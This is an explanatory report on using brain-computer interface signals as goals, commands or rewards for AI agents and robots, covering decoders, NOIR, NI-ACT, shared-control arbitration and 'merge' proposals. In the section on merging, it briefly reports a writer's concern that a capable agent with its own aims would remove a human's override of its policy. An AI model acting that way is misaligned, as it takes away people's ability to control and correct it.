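# Using brain signals as input for policies and cognition in merged human-AI systems

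## What brain-computer interfaces record and what merging with AI means

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and converts it into signals a computer can use. Some BCIs also stimulate the brain. In a demonstration that Neuralink described in October 2026, a man with a Neuralink brain implant who had lost his speech thought the words "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task. Grok, an AI agent from Elon Musk's company xAI, then did the task on his computer by itself, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme*.

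This was a prototype with a single participant, and Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that Neuralink has released no detailed figures on its accuracy or reliability. Most work on implanted BCIs aims to restore some movement or speech to paralysed people. Some people in the technology industry and in AI safety also hope that a person's decisions, or even the thinking behind them, could become a working part of an AI system. Whether that makes sense depends first on what the sensors pick up and which part of the AI system would receive it.

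### From neurons to a command

Michigan Public's *Click, speak, move* (2025) explains that a BCI usually has three parts: sensors that pick up brain activity, an interface that interprets the recordings, and a machine outside the body, such as a computer or a prosthetic hand, that carries out the result. The interface first reduces the recording to features, a short list of numbers that vary with what the person is trying to do. A typical feature is the number of spikes (the electrical pulses that neurons fire, each about a millisecond long) that one electrode picked up in the last 20 milliseconds. A decoder, an algorithm fitted to such recordings, then maps the features to an estimate of what the person intends, says or perceives. The estimate becomes a command, such as "move the cursor left" or "print this word".

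A decoder for moving a cursor can be very simple. If x is a column of spike counts from 256 electrodes, then v = Wx + b gives the cursor's horizontal and vertical speed, where W is a table of 512 weights and b is a pair of constants. To find the weights, engineers run a calibration session in which they ask the person to try to follow a target moving across the screen. For every moment of the session, they know x and the movement he was presumably attempting. They then choose the weights that bring the predicted speeds closest to the attempted ones. Many newer decoders use a neural network in place of W, but they are fitted on the same principle. Both kinds rely on the assumption that the person was attempting the movement he was asked to make, because the engineers never observe his intention directly.

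Decoding speech takes more steps. In July 2023 the neurosurgeon David Brandman implanted four small arrays, with 256 electrodes in total, in a man with slurred speech. He placed them in the left precentral gyrus, a strip of the brain's surface that coordinates the muscles used in speaking. The decoder translates activity there into phonemes, the sound units of a language, and the system assembles these into words. In Yehya's article for the University of California, Davis, the neuroscientist Sergey Stavisky says, "We're really detecting their attempt to move their muscles and talk." NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* also describes the principle as sensing the signals that arise when a person tries to talk. Brandman's research group later tested a speech interface in a participant's home.

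The implants that currently work best sit in the motor cortex, the region that controls movement. They record the attempt to act, which comes well after the deliberation that led to it, so they fall short of reading thoughts. A system that takes a person's planning as input must either record from another part of the brain or use the plan after the person has put it into words.

The signal also drifts. Tesla Mag notes that a speech implant's input varies with the participant's fatigue, his attention and the way he imagines speaking, so a decoder may do worse within days. Neuralink reported in October 2026 that it had kept decoders working for weeks without recalibration. It did so by first training feature extractors on 50,000 hours of recordings that were not labelled with what the person was attempting. These networks turn noisy signals into steadier lists of numbers for the decoder. The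 News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* adds that the company moved a model from one participant to another with 99% of its weights frozen, and that the model still beat the second participant's existing decoder. So far only the company has reported this result, but if it holds beyond one pair of people, much of what the network learns is common to different brains.

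### What each kind of sensor can resolve

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to detect voltage changes within milliseconds, but fluid, bone and skin blur the signal before it reaches the electrodes. Each electrode records the summed activity of millions of neurons.

Blood-flow imaging detects the oxygen-rich blood that flows to a patch of brain tissue over the several seconds after it becomes active. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) does this with a strong magnet, and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) does it with light that passes through the skull. A faster scanner would not shorten the delay much, because the delay comes from how slowly the blood vessels respond.

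With current technology, recording individual neurons requires a surgeon to insert electrodes into the brain tissue, close to the cells. Electrocorticography (ECoG) also requires surgery, but its electrodes lie on the brain's surface, so each one averages over many cells. The values below are approximate and vary with the equipment.

| Method | What it resolves | How fast | Medical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
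| EEG | Areas a few centimetres across | Milliseconds | No surgery; a cap with electrodes |
| fNIRS | Areas a centimetre or more across, outer brain only | Seconds | No surgery; a headset |
| fMRI | Blocks of a few millimetres, whole brain | Seconds | No surgery, but the person must lie still in a large scanner |
| ECoG | Areas of a few millimetres | Milliseconds | Surgery through the skull |
| Electrodes in the tissue | Single neurons near each electrode | Milliseconds | Surgery through the skull and into the brain |

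Implanting electrodes in the brain requires serious surgery. Vance's *The Merge* describes the operation on Noland Arbaugh, who in January 2024 became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. A surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex. Some of those threads later retracted. According to Tesla Mag's running file on the company, Neuralink then changed its methods and reports, from its own counts, a better signal in 18 of the next 20 participants and no serious adverse events from the device. In June 2026 Neuralink announced its first operation in which the threads went through the dura, the brain's tough outer membrane, and left it intact.

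Implants record from only a small part of the brain, a limitation the table doesn't show. Neuralink's device has about 1,000 electrodes and the company plans 3,000, while a human brain has tens of billions of neurons. The implant records a tiny area quickly and in detail, whereas fMRI covers the whole brain but is slow and coarse. No existing method records the whole brain both quickly and in detail, though some of the more ambitious claims about merging with AI seem to assume that one does.

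### Agents, policies and rewards

In machine learning, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts, observes the result and acts again. An agent that operates a computer typically receives an instruction and a picture of the screen and responds with clicks and keystrokes.

The agent's policy is the rule that selects its next action from what it has observed. Textbooks write it as π(a | o), the probability of taking action a given observation o. If the observation is a half-finished order form, the policy might assign probability 0.9 to clicking "next" and spread the remaining 0.1 over all other actions. In current AI agents, the rule is encoded in the adjustable numbers of a large neural network rather than written by hand.

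A reward is a number that scores an outcome, for instance 1 if the agent ordered the right coffee and 0 if it did not. In reinforcement learning, the training program lets the agent attempt a task many times and adjusts the network so that actions that tend to lead to a higher total reward become more probable. After training, an agent in everyday use usually receives no reward and runs the policy that training produced.

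Under these definitions, a brain signal can be part of the observation, as an instruction is, in which case the policy still selects every click. A decoded command can also replace the agent's own action, which gives the person direct control at that moment. If the signal serves as the reward, it changes the policy itself, and the change persists after the person takes the device off.

The decoder and the policy are easy to confuse because both are often neural networks and both sit between the person and the result. We evaluate a decoder by whether its output is correct about the person, and a policy by how well it does the task. If Grok opens the wrong file, the decoder may have misread the man's words, or the policy may have chosen a bad action even though the decoder read them correctly.

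### What people have meant by merging

Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* explains that "the Merge" is Silicon Valley's name for the idea that humans and machines will one day fuse. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the phrase as the title of a 2017 essay, in which he wrote that "a merge is probably our best-case scenario". He argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so humans and AI should be on one team. He wrote that we could merge by choosing to "plug electrodes into our brains" or by becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". If such a friendship counts, many people have already merged with AI without surgery.

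Musk has presented Neuralink as a way to help with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, but his recent public statements are about speed. In a post of 30 October 2026, which El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reproduces, he predicted that the output of Neuralink's first product "will vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". Tesla Mag notes that Neuralink has published no date or figure to go with this prediction. Even if it comes true, communicating faster with a computer does not amount to merging with it.

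In 2021, Robert Long divided the ways BCIs could matter for AI into enhancement, merge and alignment aid. Enhancement means making people more intelligent, for example by giving them new senses or extra mental capacity. Alignment aid means using brain recordings as data to train AI systems that better reflect how people think and what they approve of. Long expected enhancement and merging to need devices that write to the brain as well as read from it, but thought alignment aid could work with reading alone. He discussed alignment aid in some detail and left merging for later.

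The pseudonymous writer niplav published *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021) after looking for a clear account of how merging would work and finding none. niplav claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment research. The essay asks what, concretely, the human would contribute to the AI system, and gives three candidates: values, cognition and policies.

With input of values, the person becomes part of the AI's reward function. The system presents possible outcomes, reads from the person's brain how desirable they find each one, and looks for ways to reach the highest-rated ones. niplav doubts that the AI could skip the presentation and connect directly to whatever part of the brain holds a person's values, because the brain probably does not store ultimate goals separately from the habits and intermediate aims that serve them.

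In input of cognition, a person does part of an AI system's thinking. This reverses the familiar arrangement in which computers do part of people's thinking. Designers would identify the AI component most likely to go wrong and replace it with a human mind. niplav's main example is long-term planning. A person with a BCI would make the long-range plans, and the AI would make only the short-range ones. Another example is modelling human behaviour. If people decided that AI systems should not build detailed models of humans, the systems could consult people instead.

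With input of policies, the AI takes its choice of action from a connected human. Either the person can overwrite the agent's policy, or the agent draws its policy directly from part of the brain. niplav includes this option "as a matter of completeness" but is sceptical of it, because a capable agent with its own aims would have a reason to remove the override.

This report covers the input of policies and the input of cognition, and it discusses rewards read from the brain where they shape a policy. Both kinds of input come in degrees. A person might dictate every movement of a robot arm, choose only the object it should grasp, or name an errand and leave hundreds of separate actions to the machine. The man who thought of a task for Grok did the last of these, making the top-level choice and leaving the rest to the agent's policy. It is reasonable to doubt that this counts as merging, since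 someone with working hands could have typed the same request, and niplav suspects that most merging proposals amount to faster interaction of this kind.

### Who is building the devices

Enrollment in trials by Neuralink, which Musk founded in 2016, is small but growing quickly. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Neuralink says it has 21 participants enrolled in trials* (2026) reports the company's count as 12 people in September 2025 and 21 in January 2026. According to Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, the company put the number at "30+ participants" in November 2026, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to run a pivotal trial, the late-stage kind of study that can support an application to sell a device. The trial may enroll people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that attacks the nerve cells behind voluntary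 movement, and Neuralink's website lists it as open for recruitment. The FDA has not approved the implant itself, which remains experimental. Michigan Public wrote in 2025 that some other firms, such as Blackrock, had much more experience than Neuralink, and that others use less invasive technology.

Merge Labs is a newer company named after the idea of merging. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (15 January 2026), OpenAI announced that it was joining the company's seed round, the first stage of outside investment. It said it was investing because BCIs will offer "a natural, human-centered way for anyone to seamlessly interact with AI". Merge Labs raised $252 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). On its hiring page, Merge Labs says its long-term mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence, and that it is developing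 interfaces that connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes.

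## Reading a goal from the brain and letting a learned policy carry it out

With a cursor decoder like v = Wx + b, the person has to steer, noticing when the cursor veers off and correcting it. Engineers can instead decode once where the person wants the cursor to go and let a machine steer it there. Musallam (2004), in *Cognitive Control Signals for Neural Prosthetics*, illustrates the difference with the example of reaching for an apple. A goal signal indicates that someone intends to reach for the apple, while a trajectory signal indicates which way the hand should move to get there.

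In continuous decoding, noise enters the movement at every step, but the person can keep correcting it. When the decoder reads a goal only once, noise can't make the goal fluctuate. But if the decoder gets the goal wrong, the machine will competently carry out the wrong one from start to finish. Some systems fall between the two by blending the person's steering with the machine's. Goal decoding is the more natural starting point for using brain signals as policy input, because the AI receives a decision and has to work out the movements itself.

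### Goals in parietal and premotor cortex

Musallam's group implanted electrodes in three monkeys, mostly in the posterior parietal cortex, a region between the sensory and motor areas that helps plan movements. A target flashed on a screen and vanished, and the monkey had to remember it while keeping its hand still. During that pause, a computer decoded the target and put a cursor on it. In one session, the computer used eight parietal neurons to pick the right target out of four 64% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In another, it picked the right target out of eight 68% of the time, using sixteen neurons in the dorsal premotor cortex, which comes just before the primary motor cortex on the pathway for visually guided movement. The parietal neurons also carried information about whether the monkey expected a reward it liked, such as orange juice instead of water, which is closer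 to a preference than to a movement.

Santhanam, Ryu and colleagues (2006), in *A high-performance brain–computer interface*, then tested how quickly a goal could be decoded. Their system ignored the first 150 milliseconds after a target appeared, counted premotor spikes for a short interval and placed the cursor directly on the predicted target. A longer count gives a more accurate prediction but fewer selections per second. The best compromise for one monkey was 3.5 selections per second among eight targets, with 69% of selections correct. This came to 6.5 bits per second after accounting for errors, about four times the best earlier figure they cite. The low accuracy makes sense for a keyboard, where a wrong letter wastes a third of a second, but a robot that could spend twenty seconds fetching the wrong cup needs higher accuracy, even if selection is slower.

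In 2015, Aflalo, Kellis and colleagues reported the first recordings of this kind from human neurons in *Decoding motor imagery from the posterior parietal cortex of a tetraplegic human*. The participant had been unable to move his limbs for ten years. One of his neurons fired when he imagined bringing his hand to his mouth, but not when he imagined bringing it to his chin or ear. Of 124 neurons that responded to location, 19% coded only the goal of an imagined reach, 54% only its path, and 27% both. The researchers could classify the goal correctly more than 90% of the time using the 30 most informative neurons, pooled across several days. In another experiment, they used the decoded goal to select one of six targets directly, so the man no longer had to drive a cursor across the screen.

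Those percentages also show that the parietal cortex encodes more than goals. Mulliken, Musallam and Andersen (2008), in *Decoding Trajectories from Posterior Parietal Cortex Ensembles*, had already used its signals to let monkeys continuously control a cursor's path. Whether an interface delivers a goal or a trajectory depends partly on the brain region and partly on what engineers train the decoder to extract.

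### NOIR: choosing from a library of skills

Getting a household task done takes much more than selecting a spot on a screen. *NOIR* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) closed some of this gap by connecting an EEG cap to a robot that already had a library of skills, such as picking up an object or moving to a point. The user makes three choices.

The user first chooses an object by staring at it on a screen for ten seconds. Each object flickers at its own rate, between 6 and 10 times a second, and the user's visual cortex produces a rhythm at the same rate as the chosen object. The cap detects this rhythm. The user then chooses a skill by imagining moving the left hand, the right hand or the legs, or by resting, with each option standing for one skill. Finally, the user imagines hand movements to move a cursor to the spot where the robot should act. If the decoder guesses wrong, the user clenches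 their jaw to reject the guess.

NOIR's decoder identified the object correctly 81% of the time, the direction of the cursor 74% (guessing gives 50%) and the skill 42% (guessing gives 25%). If each attempt at choosing a skill has an independent 42% chance of success, the user needs about 2.4 attempts on average. This helps explain why a task took 20 minutes on average, with the human side taking about 80% of that time. The system detected the jaw clench every time, and NOIR would hardly have worked without it. But the clench is an electrical signal from a muscle, and a person who can produce it reliably already has a near-perfect switch that requires no brain decoding.

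Still, three healthy participants completed 15 tabletop tasks this way, and one of them did five more, including cooking sukiyaki. They used the skills in ways the designers hadn't planned. The robot could not pick up a book lying flat, so participants had it push the book to the table's edge and grip it from the side. They used the pushing skill to cut a banana. The participants did this planning themselves, as the robot's software had no planning ability of its own.

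*NOIR 2.0* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) raised the accuracy of skill selection to 61%. It also used GPT-4o, a model that processes both images and text, to propose the next object and skill from one earlier demonstration of the task. The proposals were right 83% of the time, and the user could then skip those selections. With prediction, the single participant spent 65% less time on the human part of three tasks than users of the original system had. Pouring tea, however, took 12.6 minutes with prediction and 8.9 without. Prediction also changes the user's role, because for most steps the model makes the choice based on a past example and the user only has to accept it.

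### From spikes to a grasp in NI-ACT

NOIR depends on a menu of skills that engineers prepared in advance. *NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the menu with a single trained network that performs the whole grasp, using a brief recording from the motor areas of the brain as its instruction. The recordings came from monkeys, and the robot arm was simulated.

1. The system takes a window of spikes. In the main recording this is one second of activity from 182 neural units (a unit is one neuron or a few that the electrode can't separate), counted in steps of 20 milliseconds, so the input is a table with 50 rows and 182 columns.
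2. An encoder, which here plays the part of the decoder, compresses the table into 128 numbers. From these it also computes an estimated direction, as a point on a circle, and a score for each of seven possible directions. Li and colleagues trained the encoder to get the direction right and then froze it. On recordings it had not seen in training, it picked the correct direction 91% of the time.
3. An interface passes one of these outputs on as the intent, u. The system computes u once and holds it fixed for the rest of the trial.
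4. The policy receives u, the images from two cameras and the positions of the arm's joints. It outputs the next 32 sets of joint targets, which cover about half a second, then looks again and plans the next 32.

In the notation of the previous section, the policy is now π(a | o, u), with the brain signal as a second input. The policy has to find the object in the camera images because it isn't given the object's coordinates. It learned to grasp by imitating 207 demonstrations from a scripted controller.

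Li and colleagues compared three versions of u. The crudest is a one-hot label, a list of seven numbers in which the decoded direction gets a 1 and the others get 0. The second is the estimated direction as two continuous numbers. The third is the full set of 128.

If the robot usually picks up the red cube in a certain layout during training, the policy can learn to go for the red cube and ignore the brain signal, and a video of the system would still appear to show mind control. To rule this out, Li and colleagues placed three coloured cubes at three of the seven directions and demonstrated every layout three times, once with each cube as the target. The starting camera images were therefore the same for all three targets, so a policy that relied on the scene alone would be right a third of the time. They also switched off a component of the policy that normally picks among alternative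 behaviours at random, so that only u could determine which cube to take.

### The substitution test

With the full set of 128 numbers as the intent, the robot lifted the correct cube in 27 of 30 new scenes and never lifted an incorrect one. Li and colleagues then reran the scenes with the same policy but replaced each recording with one from a trial in which the monkey had reached in another direction, and success fell to 0 of 30.

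In 14 of the 30 scenes, the substituted direction had no cube in it, so the robot was bound to fail and that zero is weaker evidence than it looks. The other 16 scenes are more informative because the substituted signal pointed to a different cube. The robot went for that cube in 13 of them, lifted nothing in 3, and never took the original target. This is strong evidence that the signal caused the choice, since a policy that chose independently of the signal would have gone to the original cube at least some of the time.

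Later runs with other recordings gave similar results on 132 scenes, with one partial exception. When the intent came from primary motor cortex activity in the second after the go signal, the robot still lifted the original cube in 11 scenes after the substitution. That encoder misread the direction in almost a quarter of recordings, so it presumably sometimes misread a substituted recording as indicating the original target.

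### What the 128 numbers add

Across all 132 test scenes, the robot completed 107 grasps with the full set of numbers, 91 with the one-hot label, and 86 with the two continuous numbers. It never lifted a wrong cube with either the full set or the label, so the difference between those two is entirely in how often it finished the grasp.

A control experiment on 102 of the scenes gives evidence against the idea that the raw neural pattern contains useful information that a label discards, such as how the monkey meant to approach the target. Li and colleagues averaged the 128 numbers over all training recordings that the encoder assigned to a given direction, and used this class prototype in place of the numbers from the individual trial, so every "left" trial produced exactly the same intent.

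| Intent passed to the policy | Length | Grasps in 102 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Full set from the individual trial | 128 | 80 |
| Class prototype for the decoded direction | 128 | 83 |
| One-hot label, added to the joint positions | 7 | 70 |
| One-hot label, through its own input | 7 | 55 |

The prototype did as well as the full set, so the benefit did not come from trial-by-trial detail. That detail had little chance to help, because Li and colleagues paired each robot demonstration with a randomly drawn recording of the same direction. The quirks of a particular recording were therefore unrelated to the movement the policy was learning. The experiment doesn't show whether such detail would help if the person were looking at the cubes while planning the grasp.

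The remaining result is an engineering one about format. Since there are only seven prototypes, each is still a label, but written as 128 numbers. It is unclear why this format helps. Neighbouring directions may have similar prototypes, which would give the policy information about which directions are close together, or a longer code may be easier for the network to use. Giving each direction a random code of 128 numbers would distinguish between these explanations, and Li and colleagues name this as the missing control.

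The size of the benefit is also uncertain. They trained each policy only once, and their statistical test (p = 0.005 for 107 against 91) covers variation between scenes but not between training runs. When they assigned different recordings to the first 30 scenes, the margin over the one-hot label shrank from six grasps to two.

### Premotor against primary motor cortex

Li and colleagues could also test whether a signal from earlier in the path from decision to action works better as input to a policy, because one monkey had electrodes in both the premotor and the primary motor cortex. The monkey reached for targets in a maze, and 79% of trials had barriers or decoys, so its hand often had to set off in a different direction from the target. When it did, a signal that follows the movement would differ from one that represents the goal.

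The premotor signal predicted the goal better than the primary motor signal in every time window. In the 400 milliseconds before the go signal, it gave the right direction 59% of the time, against 31% for the primary motor signal. With signals taken from the same second around the start of the movement, the robot completed 102 of 132 grasps using the premotor signal and 70 using the primary motor signal.

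Decoding errors explain only part of this gap. In the 114 scenes where both encoders got the direction right, the premotor policy completed 91 grasps and the primary motor policy completed 63. Perhaps the primary motor numbers vary more from trial to trial for the same direction, which would make them harder to learn from. A class prototype would remove that variation, but Li and colleagues did not try one on the primary motor signal. They also based this comparison on only one session from one animal, and they describe it as their strongest claim, with the least support.

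An experiment with a second monkey may matter more for people who can't move, because it used only brain signals from the half-second before the go signal, when the animal knew the target but had not yet moved. The robot approached the right cube in 29 of 30 scenes and lifted it in 20.

### How much of the policy is human

The brain signal selects the object, and the network determines how to grasp it. A choice among seven directions carries at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, and choosing among the three cubes on the table takes only about 1.6 bits. The system reads this choice once per grasp, which can last about 23 seconds. During the grasp, the network produces nine joint targets about sixty times a second.

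The substitution test shows that the brain's contribution was decisive, though small. But it is much weaker than taking a policy from a human brain, which is what niplav's phrase "input of policies" suggests. NI-ACT receives one of seven possible answers to a single question, both fixed in advance by its designers, rather than a rule for every situation that might come up. The intent specifies a direction in space, but not what the object is or how to hold it.

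Nor did the monkeys decide anything in the ordinary sense. A cue showed them the target and they reached for it, as in Musallam's and Santhanam's experiments. They never saw the robot or the cubes, and the robot's behaviour had no effect on them. A person connected to such a system would watch the arm, see it going for the wrong cup and want to stop it. NI-ACT has no way to receive that objection, because the intent stays fixed until the trial ends. (NOIR's users could at least clench their jaws.)

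Whether reading a goal once is better than steering continuously is also an open question. Li and colleagues did not run a continuous decoder on the same recordings and arm, so their results can't show that goal decoding takes less effort or gives better grasps. They plan to make that comparison and to run tests in which a participant may change their mind partway through.

### Drift between days

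A system that reads the goal once is also particularly vulnerable if its decoder becomes outdated. In *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly this happens in 73 sessions with one participant over five years. They found that neurons shift their baseline firing rate, which adds a constant push to the decoded velocity. After one to two weeks, the median push was 0.79 times as strong as the participant's effort towards a distant target, which makes the cursor almost impossible to control. Neurons also change which direction they respond to. This is harder to fix because subtracting a new average firing rate doesn't help.

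The usual remedy for drift is another calibration session, during which the person can't use the device for anything else. Wilson and colleagues avoided these sessions with a model that uses the cursor's path to estimate which target the person was probably heading for and how certain that estimate is. It then retrains the decoder on these estimates. The participant used the cursor for a month with no supervised retraining. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with ALS who used an implant for speech and cursor control at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months without researcher supervision, so drift evidently doesn't rule out daily use.

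Unlike cursor control, decoding one goal per task leaves no path to learn from and gives the user no chance to correct an error while it is happening. When Li and colleagues trained an encoder on three sessions and tested it on a fourth, its accuracy was 71 to 87%, compared with 91 to 99% within a session. Adding ten labelled trials per direction from the new day raised accuracy to 83 to 91%, so they expect users to need a short calibration every day.

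Recalibration creates a further problem for using the full set of 128 numbers. A newly fitted encoder may represent "left" with a quite different pattern, and a policy trained on the old patterns may not respond correctly to the new ones. The class prototypes could avoid this problem. Engineers could refit the encoder each morning, have it output only the decoded direction, and use that direction to look up the same stored 128 numbers the policy was trained on.

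## Sharing control of a movement between user and AI

A robot that reads a goal once can't respond if the user objects halfway through. In shared control, the person and the AI both issue commands throughout the movement, many times a second, and the system combines them into a single command for the cursor or arm. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give the usual formula, a weighted average:

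u = (1 − a) u_human + a u_AI

Here u_human is the decoded command, u_AI is the command the AI would give if it were steering alone, and a is the AI's share of control. The person has full control when a = 0, and the machine has full control when a = 1. Engineers call the rule that sets a "arbitration". They can fix a in advance or let it vary during the movement, for instance by raising it as the AI becomes more certain of the goal. (Some researchers use the same letter for the user's share, which reverses all the numbers.)

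Engineers can also divide control of a movement between the person and the machine instead of blending their commands. The person might position a robot hand while the machine sets its angle and grip, or the two might take turns.

### Inferring the goal, and one step of a cursor

The AI needs a goal before it can compute u_AI. It gets a list of candidates from the scene, such as the icons on a screen or the objects a camera has found on a table, and compares them with the user's movements so far. It usually assumes that people head for their goal fairly efficiently. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) sets out this assumption in detail. If effort is measured in distance, the likelihood of a path given a goal is roughly proportional to e^(−βd). The detour d is the distance travelled so far, plus the distance left to the goal,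 minus the direct distance from the start to the goal. β represents how efficient the AI expects the user to be.

Suppose a cursor starts at the centre of a screen with two icons. Icon A is 12 cm to the right and 9 cm up, and icon B is 12 cm to the right and 3 cm down. The user has so far steered the cursor 5 cm straight towards A without help. It is now 10 cm from each icon. The detour is 5 + 10 − 15 = 0 cm for A and 5 + 10 − 12.4 = 2.6 cm for B. With β = 1 per centimetre, the likelihoods are 1 and 0.07, so if the icons were equally probable at the start, A now has a probability of 1/1.07, or 0.93.

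One simple arbitration rule sets a to 0 when all goals are equally probable and to 1 when the AI is certain of the goal. For two goals, a = 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the more likely goal, so here a = 0.86.

Now the decoder outputs a command of 4 cm/s to the right and 3 cm/s down, which points straight at B. The AI's command is 4 cm/s to the right and 3 cm/s up, straight at A. The horizontal speeds are the same, and the combined vertical speed is 0.14 × (−3) + 0.86 × 3, or about 2.2 cm/s upwards, so the cursor keeps moving towards A.

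The AI's calculation is the same whether the downward command was noise in the brain signal or the user had changed his mind. The AI cannot distinguish the two at this step, so by removing most of the command's effect, it may have overridden the user.

Suppose he really wants B and keeps giving the same command for another second. The cursor still climbs by more than 2 cm. An AI that infers the goal from the cursor's path would now put the probability of A above 99%, because it would treat its own steering as evidence of what he wants. Engineers can avoid this loop by basing the inference on the decoded commands alone.

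### Blending with brain implants

*Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance* (Downey, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of blending with two people who had tetraplegia, paralysis affecting all four limbs. Each steered a robot arm through implanted electrodes while a camera system located the objects on the table. The researchers defined a 25 cm long cone around each object, which widened with distance from the object. Outside the cones, the machine's weight, a, was 0. When the user steered the hand into a cone, the system inferred that they wanted that object, and a rose along an S-shaped curve as the hand approached. By the researchers' formula, user and machine had equal weight about 15 cm from the grasping position, and a reached 0.999 at that position. The user still had to give the command to close the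 hand.

The main task was to pick up a cube and put it on a box within two minutes. The first participant succeeded in 78% of trials with blending and 22% without, and the second in 46% and 0%. Both had poor signals, the first because her implant was 31 months old and its recordings had deteriorated, and the second because the electrodes were in areas behind the motor cortex. For the first participant, most of the improvement came before the grasp. In successful trials, the robot hand typically travelled 0.70 m before the first attempt to grip the cube with blending, compared with 2.04 m without blending.

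With only one cube on the table, the AI could hardly infer the wrong goal. The second participant therefore also did a test with two cubes 10 cm apart, and the researchers told him, but not the robot, which one to lift. With blending, he lifted the correct cube in 22 of 24 trials and the wrong one once. He lifted the correct cube in 11 of 24 trials without blending.

### The UCLA copilots

A group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), led by the engineer Jonathan Kao, tried AI assistance with EEG instead of implants and published its study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in September 2025. The study had four participants, three without motor impairments and one man paralysed from the waist down, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025).

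The decoder first used a neural network to estimate which movement the participant was making or attempting, such as moving the left leg. It then used a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, to turn these estimates into a velocity.

EEG also picks up electrical signals from eye movements, and people tend to look where they want a cursor to go. To keep the decoder from relying on these signals, Kao's group trained it on sessions in which a prompt such as "Left Leg" appeared at unrelated positions on the screen. The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* reports that the researchers could not recover the prompt's position from the trained network consistently better than chance. This is good evidence that the decoder was not just decoding eye movements.

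One AI copilot helped with a cursor and another with a robot arm. In *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (Hart, 2025), team member Sangjoon Lee says the AI infers intent from the surroundings (for example, video of the arm), the dynamics of the task, the history of control, and the decoder's current output.

The group used reinforcement learning to train the cursor copilot, a small network with a memory of earlier steps. Participants had 24 seconds to move the cursor to whichever of eight targets on a circle was lit and hold it there for half a second. With the copilot, the paralysed man controlled the cursor 3.9 times better and the other participants 2.1 times better, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*. In April 2025, the group's own dataset record, *Data* (2025), had given the man's improvement as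 4.3 times.

The participant and the robot-arm copilot mostly controlled different parts of the movement rather than blending their commands. A camera and an object-recognition model located four blocks and four crosses on a table. The participant steered the arm above the table, and when the arm came within 2.54 cm of the centre of an available block or cross, it automatically picked up or put down a block. When the task was to move a single block, the paralysed man succeeded in 0 of 32 attempts without the copilot and 10 of 32 with it. The other three participants together succeeded in 25 of 80 attempts without it and 63 of 80 with it. In a longer task, the paralysed man moved four blocks to their assigned crosses in about six and a half minutes with the copilot, and could not complete the task without it.

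The supplement describes no run with a meaningless signal in place of the EEG, but its task rules allow a rough estimate of what the copilots could have achieved without a useful brain signal. An arm that went to a random block and then a random cross would complete the single-block task one time in sixteen, or about twice in 32 attempts. The paralysed man's ten successes are well above that, so his signal probably contributed.

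The cursor task is harder to judge this way. Stopping on a wrong target did not end a trial, so a copilot that visited the eight targets in turn could have reached the right one before time ran out, whatever the participant wanted. Nothing suggests that the copilot did this, but a run with a substituted signal, like the one Li and colleagues did with their robot, would rule it out.

The copilot also needs a usable EEG signal from the user. The group tested two other people with paraplegia for a day each but did not continue with them, because their EEG didn't vary enough with attempted leg movements. Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), calls the work a preliminary proof of concept and notes that it involved only one patient and no tasks designed to resemble daily life.

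### How much to automate

*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo et al., 2026) compared three levels of assistance in 30 healthy adults, who worked in 15 pairs in a simulated kitchen. Each person controlled one robot, and a pair succeeded if both people got their assigned food and drink within ten minutes.

In assisted teleoperation, users drove the robot by looking at direction zones on the screen. They chose objects by gaze, then chose between two actions by imagining movements, which an EEG decoder detected. Shared autonomy was similar, except that users only looked at a destination and the robot drove there itself. In full automation, users chose a meal and a drink through EEG, and the robot did everything else. Users could cancel an EEG choice by clenching their jaw before the robot acted on it. The three levels differed in how they divided the work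 between user and robot, and none used the blending formula.

| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful pairs | 2 of 15 (13.3%) | 12 of 15 (80%) | 10 of 15 (66.7%) |
| Average time to complete the task | 483 s | 425 s | 151 s |
| Average time spent giving commands | 250 s | 143 s | 17 s |

Both of the more automated levels clearly beat teleoperation. Shared autonomy's 80% and full automation's 66.7% differ by only two pairs, which is not statistically significant, so the result does not show that shared autonomy is more reliable in general. The design also favoured shared autonomy in one respect, because users selected objects with an eye tracker under shared autonomy but with EEG under full automation. In offline tests, the EEG decoder was right only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

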